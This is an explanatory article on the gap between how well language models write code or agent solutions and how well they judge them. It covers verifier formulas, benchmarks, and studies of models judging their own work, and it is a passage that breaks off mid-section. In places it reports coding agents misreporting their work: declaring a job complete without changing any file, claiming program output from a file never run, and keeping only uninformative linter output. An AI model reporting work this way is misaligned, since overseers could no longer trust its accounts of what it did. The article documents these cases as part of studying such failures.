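# The Generation–Verification Gap for Code and Agent Tasks

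## What it means to judge a solution better than one produces it

The generation–verification gap is the difference between a language model's ability to write solutions to problems and its ability to judge solutions it is given. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap precisely as the rise in average correctness when a verifier's judgments decide which of a generator's outputs to keep, or how much weight each one gets. Many researchers use the term more loosely, for any case in which a model recognises a right answer more reliably than it produces one.

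The ability to judge solutions matters most for agents. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it judges the work finished. A computer-use agent does the same with websites and applications. Often nobody checks the work before the agent reports success, so a model needs good judgment to catch its own mistakes and avoid reporting that a broken program works.

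*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of agents being overconfident about a patch that fails. A software engineer wants an agent to fix an error in an authentication service. Before any code exists, a second agent reads the repository and estimates a 72% chance of success. Another agent watches the work in progress and estimates 78%. Once the patch is complete, a reviewing agent estimates 92%. The engineer then asks for a hostile review, and an agent told to look for bugs still estimates 85%. All of these agents run on the same underlying model as the agent that wrote the patch.

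In this story the agent that writes the patch is the generator, or solver. The verifier, or judge, decides whether the patch is correct, and could be a model, a test suite, a proof checker or the engineer. If the engineer merges the patch because of the 92%, that is a false acceptance, meaning the verifier has passed a wrong solution. A false rejection occurs when the verifier rejects a correct solution, which wastes time and can lead the agent to try to fix code that already worked.

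In self-critique, which some papers call intrinsic self-correction, a model reviews its own output with no new information from outside. Execution feedback is the program output, error messages, test results or environment state that a model gets by running something. The model may write the tests itself from the task description (self-generated tests), or someone may supply tests already known to be correct (oracle tests), often the same ones used for grading.

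### Judging, filtering and revising

"Verification is easier than generation" can mean that a model is right more often when judging solutions than when solving problems, or that the solutions it accepts are correct more often than the ones it writes. People also take it to mean that a model's answers improve when it revises them. These are separate claims, and some arithmetic shows how much they can differ.

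Suppose an agent writes 100 patches and 35 are correct, which was the success rate of GPT-5.2-Codex in experiments by Kaddour and colleagues. A judge that rejects four out of five patches at random accepts 7 of the correct patches and 13 of the wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 59 times (7 acceptances and 52 rejections), compared with 35 for the solver, so it looks better than the solver. But only 7 of the 20 patches it accepted are correct, which is 35%, the same rate as before filtering.

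Suppose a solver gets 90 of 100 patches right, and a judge accepts 80 of those 90 along with 2 of the 10 bad ones. The judge is right 88 times, slightly less often than the solver. Filtering still helps, because 80 of the 82 accepted patches are correct, or nearly 98%. But using the same judgments to choose which patches to revise can make the results worse. If the model revises the 18 patches it rejected, breaking 5 of the 10 good ones and repairing 2 of the 8 bad ones, the number of correct patches falls from 90 to 87.

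Real models show similar splits between judging and solving. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The model accurately distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones, but it could not generate a single correct route for any network in the training or test sets. Filtering needs coverage, meaning that at least one of several sampled solutions has to be correct, so a filter would have had no correct routes to keep from this model's samples.

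*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and general knowledge. Models that solved more problems also judged solutions more accurately. But when a model filtered its own solutions, the verifier gain (the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the share of all solutions that are correct) was small and did not grow with the model's solving ability. Strong solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers that they or closely related models had written. Song and colleagues found that small models such as Llama-2 7B got no benefit from filtering with nearly all the verification methods tested, even though these models solved a fair number of the mathematics problems.

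A model's accuracy as a judge is also not directly comparable to its accuracy as a solver, because a judge choosing between "correct" and "incorrect" can score well by guessing. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) corrects for this by subtracting the score of a judge that always gives the more likely verdict. If one candidate in ten is wrong, that baseline judge scores 90%, so a judge has to score higher than that to count as useful. The choice of wrong candidates matters too, because "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London".

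In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems step by step. The share of steps they labelled correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right, which is some evidence that they judge steps better than they produce them. However, a judge that passed every step would match the solver's rate exactly without detecting any errors, and the weaker judges in the benchmark did pass almost everything.

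Davidson and colleagues also point out that researchers talk about "the" gap in settings with little in common. Recognising a fact is easier than recalling it, and recognising good prose is easier than writing it, but for different reasons. For computational problems, the intuition comes from complexity theory, where some problems have solutions that are hard to find but quick to check. Programming seems to fit this description only in part. The rules of Sudoku determine whether a completed grid is correct, but a bug report usually doesn't specify what would count as a fix, so somebody has to work that out.

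### Where the question came from

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) popularized the idea with a simple method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They trained a model on grade-school word problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, and labelled each solution by whether it reached the right final answer. They then trained a second model to predict the label. For each new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the second model scored highest. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times bigger.

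The same experiments showed the method's limits. Some solutions reached the right number through bad reasoning and were still labeled correct. Performance rose as the verifier ranked more candidates, up to 400, and then began to fall. The researchers attributed the fall to a wide enough search turning up wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly. They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did better than the reverse, and suspected that the verifier relied on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the work thoroughly.

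That verifier had training labels from known answers. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, studied how well models find fault with their own work, and separated telling that an answer is bad (discrimination) from putting the fault into words (critique). To compare both with generation on one scale, the team measured the average quality of a single answer, then the quality of the answer chosen from a pair, using either the discriminator or critiques to choose. Both methods beat a single answer, except where the models could not do the task at all. On summarisation, critique lagged behind discrimination, and larger models did not close the gap. The models could apparently tell that some summaries were poor but not say what was wrong. Revision helped large models but did little or nothing for small ones. The paper lists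 as one of its limitations that "Evaluation is not always easier than generation."

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed models their own answers and asked whether each was true or false. They recorded the probability each model gave to "true", called P(True). On a set of tasks that included short Python functions, their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was correct much more often on answers with a P(True) above 50% than on its answers overall. The difference grew with model size. Without a few examples in the prompt, the model's probabilities were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. Its own answers were also harder for it to judge than those of smaller models. The team also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. The 72% in the story of the authentication service is the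 same kind of forecast, for a long job instead of a single question.

### What the checker can see and do

None of these early judges ran programs to evaluate solutions. A coding agent usually can, and this probably matters more than the wording of the review prompt. One can rank checks by how much they rely on information from outside the model.

Of the ways a model can check its own solution, rereading offers the least advantage over generating it, because whatever misunderstanding caused an error is likely to still be there on the second reading.

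Reasoning through the code reveals more, because the reviewer follows a value from one function to the next to see where it ends up. Kaddour and colleagues give an example from OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, in which a one-line patch added an identifier to the list of fields that the site fetches. An ordinary reviewer found the change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of success. A reviewer instructed to find problems noticed that a later function would drop the field from the response, and gave it 25%. The patch failed. Both reviewers had the same read-only access to the repository, so either could have found the evidence.

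Running the code on self-generated tests shows how it actually behaves, but the model still chooses the expected results. An agent that has misread the task can write a test with the same misreading, and the faulty patch will pass it. A model that judges solutions well may also still be bad at writing checks. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models had to list every acceptable answer in advance, and their main error was leaving out valid ones. A checker with that defect rejects correct solutions.

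The value of execution feedback also depends on how the agent uses it. In one case from *AgentSWE* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, although the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a tool that scans code for likely mistakes, but kept only a line of output giving the number of files checked and the time taken. That line shows that the linter ran, but not what it found. An agent can also misread the evidence and still reach a correct verdict. In one experiment from Gao's *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (2026), all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts.

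Because the model does not write the oracle tests, they avoid the risk that it misread the task when writing them. They are still not a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts a wrong solution, and they also reject good solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 programming tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so many valid fixes failed before the test checked their behavior. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the successor benchmark were broken, with flaws that included tests that checked too little to reject incomplete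 fixes. Outside a benchmark, an agent often has no oracle tests, so results that depend on them are weak evidence of what it could do alone.

The most direct check is to inspect the final state of the environment. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that resumed an interrupted job with a clean copy of the repository and a task list with nearly every item ticked. It ticked the remaining items and declared the job complete without having changed a file. This is a false success, a report of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. Inspecting the repository would have exposed it, but rereading the task list could not have. When the task is to book a flight, the record in the airline's database is more or less the outcome. After a bug fix, however, the state of the repository shows only that the patch is there, and somebody still has to test what it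 does.

### Benchmarks and scores

Most of the evidence comes from a small number of benchmarks, and they differ in what decides success.

- HumanEval has 164 short Python functions for the model to write from a description, with unit tests for each.
- MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) has about a thousand entry-level Python tasks with three tests each.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems and keeps adding new ones, so that models are less likely to have met them in training; *LiveCodeBench* (2024) also found signs that some models had overfitted to HumanEval.
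- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, and hidden tests check both that the fix works and that nothing else broke. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, because of the flawed tests and because models had seen some of the solutions in training.
- SWE-bench Pro, by Deng and Da (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, and their colleagues, has 1,865 longer tasks from 41 repositories, many of which need changes to several files. The best pass rate on its public portion went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.
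- τ²-bench simulates customer service, and Barres and Dong (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, designed it so that the agent and a simulated user both act on a shared environment through tools. In the airline and retail tasks, as *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains, scoring includes a check of the database after the conversation.
- AppWorld has 750 everyday tasks across nine simulated applications, such as email and payments. According to *ProST* (2025), hand-written assertions about the final state of the database decide whether the agent succeeded.

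When a judge gives a probability instead of a yes or no, two more measures apply. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure; random guessing would give 0.5. Overconfidence is the average predicted chance of success minus the actual success rate.

Suppose an agent writes five patches and predicts each one's chance of working. It gave 90% and 70% to the two that work, and 80%, 60% and 50% to the three that fail. There are six ways to pair a success with a failure, and the success has the higher prediction in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The average prediction is 70% and the success rate is 40%, so the agent is overconfident by 30 points. Subtracting 30 points from every prediction removes the overconfidence but leaves the AUROC unchanged.

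When GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished patches, it predicted an average success rate of 73%, but the actual rate was 35%. Its AUROC was 0.58, and the sample of 100 tasks was too small to rule out guessing. When Kaddour and colleagues told it to look for bugs, its estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and by 12 on patches that failed. The lower estimates gave a more realistic idea of how many patches were bad, but they were still not a good way to tell which ones, since the AUROC was 0.55, no better than before.

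## Theory: when a checker adds anything

The usual reason to expect checking to be easier than solving comes from complexity theory, which studies how the number of steps a problem takes grows with the size of the input. For problems in the class P, an algorithm can find the answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For problems in NP, an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not anyone knows a quick way to find one.

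Map colouring is a standard example. Suppose the task is to colour a map of 50 regions with three colours so that no two neighbours match. There are 3^50 possible colourings, about 7 × 10^23, and no known method is fast on every map. Checking a finished colouring only requires comparing each pair of neighbours, and a flat map of 50 regions has at most 144 such pairs.

A checker can always be used as a solver by testing candidates until one passes. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the gap between solving and checking is therefore the computation needed for the search. Whether a cleverer method can always avoid this search is the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

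The comparison also depends on how many correct answers there are. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) notes that when only one answer is correct, a solver can check any proposal by solving the problem and comparing answers. When many answers are correct, solving can be easier than checking, because the solver needs only one of them while the checker has to handle every borderline case. Programming is often like this. A first-year student can write a program that sorts a list, but deciding whether someone else's program sorts every list correctly can be very hard.

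### Fast checks and accurate checks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that a problem's complexity is the largest number of steps that the most efficient correct algorithm needs on inputs of a given size. This measure assumes that the algorithm is always right. A language model will return a verdict on any input, but the verdict may be wrong, so a model used as a checker should be judged by how often it is wrong.

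A check that takes little computation can still go wrong most of the time. Suppose a model compares the colours of two neighbouring regions correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. On a map with 144 pairs of neighbours, it will approve a valid colouring with probability 0.99^144, or about 24%.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, object that the complexity argument is irrelevant to the extent that models work by approximate retrieval, reproducing patterns close to those in their training data. The difficulty of a task would then depend on how much similar text the model had seen, and the number of steps in an ideal algorithm would hardly matter. In their experiments, GPT-4 often rejected its own valid solutions, which at least shows that a check that is easy for a computer can be hard for a model.

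But a retrieval system could also have a gap. Davidson and colleagues trained eight models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it. One plausible reason is that a verdict only requires choosing between two words, while an answer requires getting a whole sequence right. In the same experiments, after the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models stated only the new version but accepted both as true. A code reviewer with this defect might approve calls that use a library function's old name as well as its new one.

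So the complexity argument is a good reason to write checkers as ordinary programs where the task allows it, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a model will judge well.

### Checking a program against what somebody wanted

Many coding tasks have no quick and exact check. If some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Henry Gordon Rice proved this result, known as Rice's theorem, in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

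A checker that could tell whether any given program squares its input could also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program A ever finishes on an input i. We would write a new program that runs A on i, discards the result, and then returns the square of its own input. The new program squares its input if and only if A finishes on i, so checking it would tell us whether A halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do that for every program.

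The theorem is less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. People can still prove that a particular program is correct, and programmers can make this easier by writing in a restricted style or adding annotations for a proof checker. The theorem also doesn't apply to a function with a finite set of inputs and a time limit, because a tester could in principle try every input. But a function of two 32-bit integers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

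Real test suites check a handful of inputs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe a HumanEval task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. One model's function returned those numbers without their decimal parts, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

Tests are much better at showing that a program is wrong than that it is correct. One input with a wrong output proves the program wrong, and anybody can run it again. A correct program usually has no proof that short. Any advantage that complexity theory gives to checking programs therefore applies more to finding faults than to certifying that there are none.

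All of this assumes that somebody has written down what counts as correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that verification has become the harder task for coding agents, partly because people often can't say what they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. Some of the training tasks it examined had instructions of only a few words, or referred to private Slack discussions that the agent could not open. Some tests required the program to reproduce a typo. A checker could not work out what the user wanted from material like this, however much computation it used.

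### Defining the gap

Whether a model's checks help is therefore something to measure. Song and colleagues write the gap between a generator f and a verifier g as

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

where J is the average utility of the outputs over all tasks. If a correct output counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, J is simply accuracy. Reweighting multiplies the probability of each output by a weight based on the verifier's score, then rescales the probabilities for each task so that they add up to one. A filter is the special case in which the weight is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest.

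Suppose an agent working on one task writes patch A 35% of the time, patch B 45% and patch C 20%, and only A works. A judge scores them 9, 8 and 3 out of 10. Keeping patches that score 7 or more leaves A and B, so the share of correct patches rises from 35% to 35/80, or 44%, a gap of 9 points. With a threshold of 9, only A remains and the gap is 65 points. The judge is the same in both cases, so the measured gap depends on how the scores are used as well as on the judge.

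The gap is also limited when the solver is already good: one that is right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining mistakes are likely to be subtle. Song and colleagues therefore define a relative gap too. For each task, they divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible, then average over tasks. A rise from 99% to 99.5% on a task gives a relative gap of one half, as does a rise from 35% to 67.5%.

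The gap is positive whenever the weights correlate positively with correctness on every task. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, Bayes' rule gives the exact size of the benefit.

### What an acceptance is worth

Let p be the share of the solver's solutions that are correct. Let T be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, and F the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Of all solutions, a fraction pT are correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)F are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are correct, called precision, is therefore

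precision = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Lu and colleagues subtract p from this to get verifier gain, and some algebra turns the result into

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(T − F) / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Unless the solver is always right or always wrong, filtering helps exactly when T > F, meaning that the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives an equivalent formula for a system that may resample freely, by treating selection as moving probability from wrong answers to right ones.

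The table applies these formulas to three judges, first with a solver that is right 35% of the time, as GPT-5.2-Codex was in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues, then with one that is right 90% of the time. The lenient judge has T = 0.9 and F = 0.6, and the strict judge has T = 0.9 and F = 0.1.

| Solver accuracy | Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct among accepted | Correct among rejected |
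|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Always answers "wrong" | 65% | Accepts nothing | 35% |
| 35% | Lenient | 57.5% | 45% | 12% |
| 35% | Strict | 90% | 83% | 6% |
| 90% | Always answers "wrong" | 10% | Accepts nothing | 90% |
| 90% | Lenient | 85% | 93% | 69% |
| 90% | Strict | 90% | 99% | 50% |

With the weaker solver, the judge that always answers "wrong" is right 65% of the time, but it doesn't help select correct solutions. The lenient judge is right less often, yet it raises the share of correct solutions by 10 percentage points.

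With the stronger solver, the lenient judge adds only 3 points and the strict judge adds 9. Half of the solutions that the strict judge rejects are correct, as are more than two thirds of those that the lenient judge rejects (last column). Revising rejected work can therefore lower a good solver's accuracy.

The relative gap behaves differently. With the same T and F, the lenient judge closes 15% of the distance to perfect accuracy for the weaker solver and 31% for the stronger one. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grows with pre-training compute, at least for some verification methods. Part of that growth may occur because larger models solve more problems, which raises the relative gap even when T and F stay the same.

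Filtering helps when T − F is positive, but how much it helps depends on the ratio T/F, because an acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by T/F. A judge with T = 0.35 and F = 0.05 has the same difference as the lenient judge, 0.3, but it raises the weaker solver from 35% to 79%. It also rejects 65% of the correct solutions. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, give the average number of attempts before an acceptance as 1/(pT + (1 − p)F). For the weaker solver, this is 1.4 with the lenient judge and 6.5 with the stricter one.

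Real judges can be more lenient than any in the table. In *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025), a model built on Llama 3.1 70B solved 385 of 500 mathematics problems correctly. When it checked its own solutions, it accepted all 385 correct ones and 100 of the 115 wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted solutions would have raised its accuracy from 77% to 79%.

### Errors that solver and judge share

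F depends on the solver as well as the judge, because it counts only the mistakes that this solver makes. A judge can do well on other models' mistakes and badly on this solver's.

Suppose half of the weaker solver's wrong solutions come from misunderstandings that the strict judge shares, so the judge accepts them as often as it accepts correct ones. F rises to 0.5 (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), and precision falls from 83% to 49%. The same judge would still be right 90% of the time on an unrelated solver's work, so its average accuracy would not reveal this drop.

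More reviews of the same kind barely help. Requiring three strict reviews to accept a solution would raise precision from 83% to 99.7% if their errors were independent. But if half of the wrong solutions come from shared misunderstandings, three unanimous reviews reach only 52% precision. Self-review should work better on slips, such as a mistyped variable name, because whatever caused the slip is unlikely to make the model miss it on a second reading.

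*Verification Mirage* (2026) measured the effect with questions about medical images. Six models judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context that didn't identify which model had written each answer. After adjusting for some judges being more lenient and some models' mistakes being easier to accept, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it.

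Applying these ratios to the strict judge would raise F from 10% to between 20% and 49%. Precision for the weaker solver would fall from 83% to between 70% and 50%. Medical images are very different from code, so the effect may not be the same size for code.

On hard mathematics, *Hard2Verify* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct responses but 85% of GPT-5's. It was also worse at rejecting its own wrong responses than those of the other models. Similarity explains only part of this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three judges, had trouble catching the stronger models' mistakes, and all three judges, including Sonnet 4 itself, caught Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily.

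### Why more attempts hit a ceiling

One way to compensate for an unreliable solver is to keep sampling until a solution passes the check. If the check is sound, F is zero, so every accepted solution is correct and extra attempts can only help. With any other check, each attempt is also another chance to accept a wrong solution. Coverage approaches 100% with more attempts, but the accuracy of the accepted solution stays at the precision given by the formula, which is 45% for the weaker solver with the lenient judge.

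Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, using each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the ground truth. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. Several models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. The formula predicts some of this, because a lower p means lower precision even when the tests are equally good at catching each model's mistakes. The researchers suspect that weaker models also write more fragile code.

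Their theoretical model also accounts for differences in task difficulty. It uses values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, where 58% of tasks were easy for the model and the rest were hard. The model solved easy tasks 87% of the time and hard ones 13% of the time, and the tests accepted every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, a solution that passes at the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first attempt fails the tests, the task is probably hard, so a solution that passes at the second attempt is correct only 58% of the time. At the third attempt, this falls to 42%.

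Sampling until an attempt passes would raise accuracy on these tasks from 56% to a ceiling of 72%. Verifier gain calculated from first attempts on all tasks together would put that ceiling at 84%, because it does not account for most of the extra attempts going to hard tasks. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, verifier gain correlated more closely with the real improvement when they allowed ten attempts instead of three. But a correlation can be strong even if every prediction is too high.

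Raising the threshold of a judge that gives scores lowers both T and F. Dorner and colleagues show that the ceiling then depends on the ratio of T to F among the few solutions that still pass. Resampling can reach 100% only if some correct solutions score higher than every wrong one. Shared misunderstandings are especially harmful because the judge may well give its highest scores to solutions based on them.

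The same paper proves that early results are a poor guide to the accuracy ceiling. Two judges can produce identical accuracy over the first few samples, but with more samples, one can lead to perfect accuracy while the other brings no further improvement. A team that saw good returns from five samples per task could not safely conclude that fifty would do better.

### Submit, keep checking or report doubt

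An agent deciding whether it has finished can use the same arithmetic. Let q be the chance that its solution is correct, given everything it has observed. Let a be the cost of a false success, and b the cost of reporting doubt about a correct solution, such as an engineer's time on an unnecessary review. Submitting has an expected cost of (1 − q)a and reporting doubt has an expected cost of qb, so submitting is better when

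q > a / (a + b)

If the two errors are equally bad, the agent should submit when its solution is more than 50% likely to be correct. The threshold rises to 80% if a false success is four times as bad as the other error, and to 89% if it is eight times as bad.

Before any check, q equals p. The agent should submit after an acceptance if T/F is greater than (a/b) × (1 − p)/p. For the solver with 35% accuracy and a/b = 4, the check has to accept correct solutions at least 7.4 times as often as wrong ones. The strict judge's ratio is 9, which is high enough to justify submitting. The lenient judge's is 1.5, so the agent should report doubt even after an acceptance.

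Another check is worth running only if its result could change the decision and the expected saving is more than the check costs. With the weaker solver and the same cost ratio, the lenient judge is worth nothing, because the agent will report doubt whatever the verdict. If an unnecessary review costs 1, the strict judge lowers the expected cost from 0.35 to about 0.30. With the solver that is right 90% of the time, the agent would submit every answer without a check, at an expected cost of 0.40. The lenient judge lowers that to 0.33 and the strict judge to 0.13. In this example, a check is worth more with the better solver, because without one the agent would submit all of that solver's failures.

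A second check needs its own T and F, measured on solutions that passed the first. Most wrong solutions that pass one reading will probably pass another by the same model, so the ratio of T to F for a second reading is close to 1. Running the program after the first reading is likely to reveal more than reading it again.

An agent can also try to repair a rejected solution. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that, on average, about 93% of the errors detected by command-line agents were real, but the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. A concrete error is therefore a good reason to keep working. Passing the same check afterwards should count for less than passing at the first attempt, because the failure suggests a harder task. With the HumanEval values above and a four-to-one cost ratio, an agent should submit a solution that passes at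 the first attempt (84% likely to be correct) but report doubt about a fresh solution that passes at the second (58%). An agent that learns from the error message may do better than one that just samples again.

The rule depends on an accurate value of q. If a false success is twice as bad as an unnecessary review, the threshold is 67%, so an agent that trusted GPT-5.2-Codex's overconfident average estimate of 73% would submit when it should report doubt. The success rate on similar past tasks is a safer starting estimate of q. T and F should be estimated from the same solver's past work, using outcomes established by something other than the judge.

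## Measurements of the same model as solver and as judge

The value of a check depends on T and F, the shares of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. To measure them for a model judging its own work, researchers sample its solutions to problems with known answers, ask the same model to judge each solution, and compare its verdicts with the known answers. The judge can read the solution and usually reasons in writing, but it cannot run anything or change the answer. The experiment therefore measures discrimination, which is how well the model tells its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

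### Filtering a model's own answers

Song and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem and collected one verdict on each solution. They tested base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. A base model has learned to predict text but has not been trained further to follow instructions or reason at length. Most problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems.

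The researchers asked for verdicts in several ways. They measured the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct", or had it reason in writing before giving a yes or no or a score out of ten. They also ran knockout tournaments in which the model picked the better of two solutions. Written reasoning was more dependable than the probability, because it helped every medium-sized and large model, while the probability did not help some models with as many as 32 billion parameters. However, the scores were generous, and every model gave 10 more often than any other score.

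Whether the smallest models benefit from filtering depends partly on the threshold. Filtering by the probability of "Correct" raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 0.5B by 3.4 points at the best-performing threshold.

The relative gap, which measures improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, rose steadily with pretraining compute when models gave scores out of ten. The plain gap showed no such trend. Filtering by score added 0.6, 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 points for the four Qwen-2 models, from smallest to largest. The 72B model gained about as many points as the 7B model but had fewer mistakes left to remove.

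When the researchers paired models of different sizes, the gain grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the solver, presumably because larger solvers make subtler mistakes. Combining different kinds of verdict also helped. Qwen-2 72B gained at most 2.5 points from any single method, but 3.7 from keeping only the solutions that passed three of them. So a second verdict from the same model may help more if the model has to answer a different kind of question.

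Filtering barely helped on some tasks. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and filtering changed that by less than a point. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check its answer against. A Sudoku grid is easier to check, because that only means looking for repeated digits, but on four-by-four puzzles only the largest models gained. Qwen-2 72B solved 9% of them and filtering added 17 points, while the 7B model solved 2% and gained nothing. The smaller models apparently could not carry out the check.

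The trivia result seems to conflict with Davidson and colleagues, who found that models often recognise facts that they cannot recall. When asked about basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score for only half of them. Yet it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If it did equally well on its own answers, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to 87%. However, the researchers made up the incorrect scores themselves. A wrong score that the model generates is probably one it rates as plausible, and so is harder for it to reject. The near-zero gains on Natural Questions fit this explanation, although they come from older models and different questions.

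### Judging relatives and strangers

Lu and colleagues extended these measurements to post-trained models, which are trained further after pretraining. Their study covers 37 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. The main results on self-judging come from the 21 post-trained models. The other 16 are base models: 12 from the Qwen families, used to study the effects of post-training, and four Llama models that the paper omits from its description of the setup.

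Each model judged its own solutions, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families. Filtering helped least when a model judged itself, somewhat more when it judged others in its family, and most when it judged models from other families. Better solvers accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

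To test their suspicion that judges favour solutions resembling their own, the researchers converted solutions from 12 models into vectors that represent meaning, and used these to measure how similar each pair of models' solutions were. Judges accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions were similar to theirs, and the benefit of cross-family filtering fell as similarity rose. These are correlations, and the model families overlap. For example, the four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models retrained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

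Models from different families can also make the same mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and larger, more accurate models made more similar errors.

In a comparison of base and post-trained Qwen models, post-training made the models much better solvers, especially in the Qwen3 family. It also made them accept more of their own wrong answers, so they gained less from filtering their own work, but they became more useful as judges of other model families' answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, likewise found that training a model to solve problems better does not improve its self-checking to match.

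*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a similar result for judges that compare their own answer with another model's. The three larger models judged more accurately overall, but their accuracy dropped more than the smaller models' did when their own answer was the wrong one.

### Why newer models gain less from a second look

Song and colleagues found that self-checking helps more as models grow, at least in relative terms, while Lu and colleagues found that it does almost nothing for the strongest models. Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models already check their work while solving. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers and often reconsiders a step. If it catches the mistakes it can catch during that process, the ones left for a second pass will mostly be mistakes it cannot detect.

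To test this, Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Only these older families still gained something from judging their own solutions.

The hypothesis is plausible, but a keyword search is weak evidence for it. A model can write "wait" without finding or fixing any errors, and these families differ in many other ways. A better test would be to prevent a reasoning model from checking its work while it solves a problem, then measure whether a separate check becomes more useful.

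Differences in method also explain part of the conflict. Song and colleagues limited each output to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), which left a model little room to reconsider its work, while Lu and colleagues allowed 8,192. Song and colleagues also found the upward trend in the relative gap, whereas verifier gain is an absolute difference in accuracy. They found no upward trend in the absolute gap either.

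If the hypothesis is right, a coding agent that has already reconsidered its patch several times should gain little from reviewing it again.

### Picking one of several attempts

An agent that has made several attempts must choose one to submit. A perfect judge would find a correct solution whenever there is one, so the best possible result is coverage. Headroom is the difference between coverage and the accuracy of a single attempt, and the share of it that a judge recovers is

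headroom recovered = (accuracy of the chosen answers − accuracy of a single attempt) / (coverage − accuracy of a single attempt)

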